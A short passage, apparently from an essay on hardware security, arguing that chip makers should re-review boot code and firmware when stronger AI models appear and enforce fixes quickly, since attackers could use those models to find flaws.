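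The manufacturer should therefore repeat the review whenever a much stronger model becomes available, and include every stepping still in use. Ideally it would get access to the model before the public does. A few weeks' lead could be enough to prepare a firmware fix, but the verifier would also have to require that fix quickly. Intel's default of waiting a year before it enforces an update would give attackers most of that year to find the same flaw with the same model. Read-only boot code may be impossible to fix, so the best protection is to keep it very short and review it as thoroughly as possible before tape-out.
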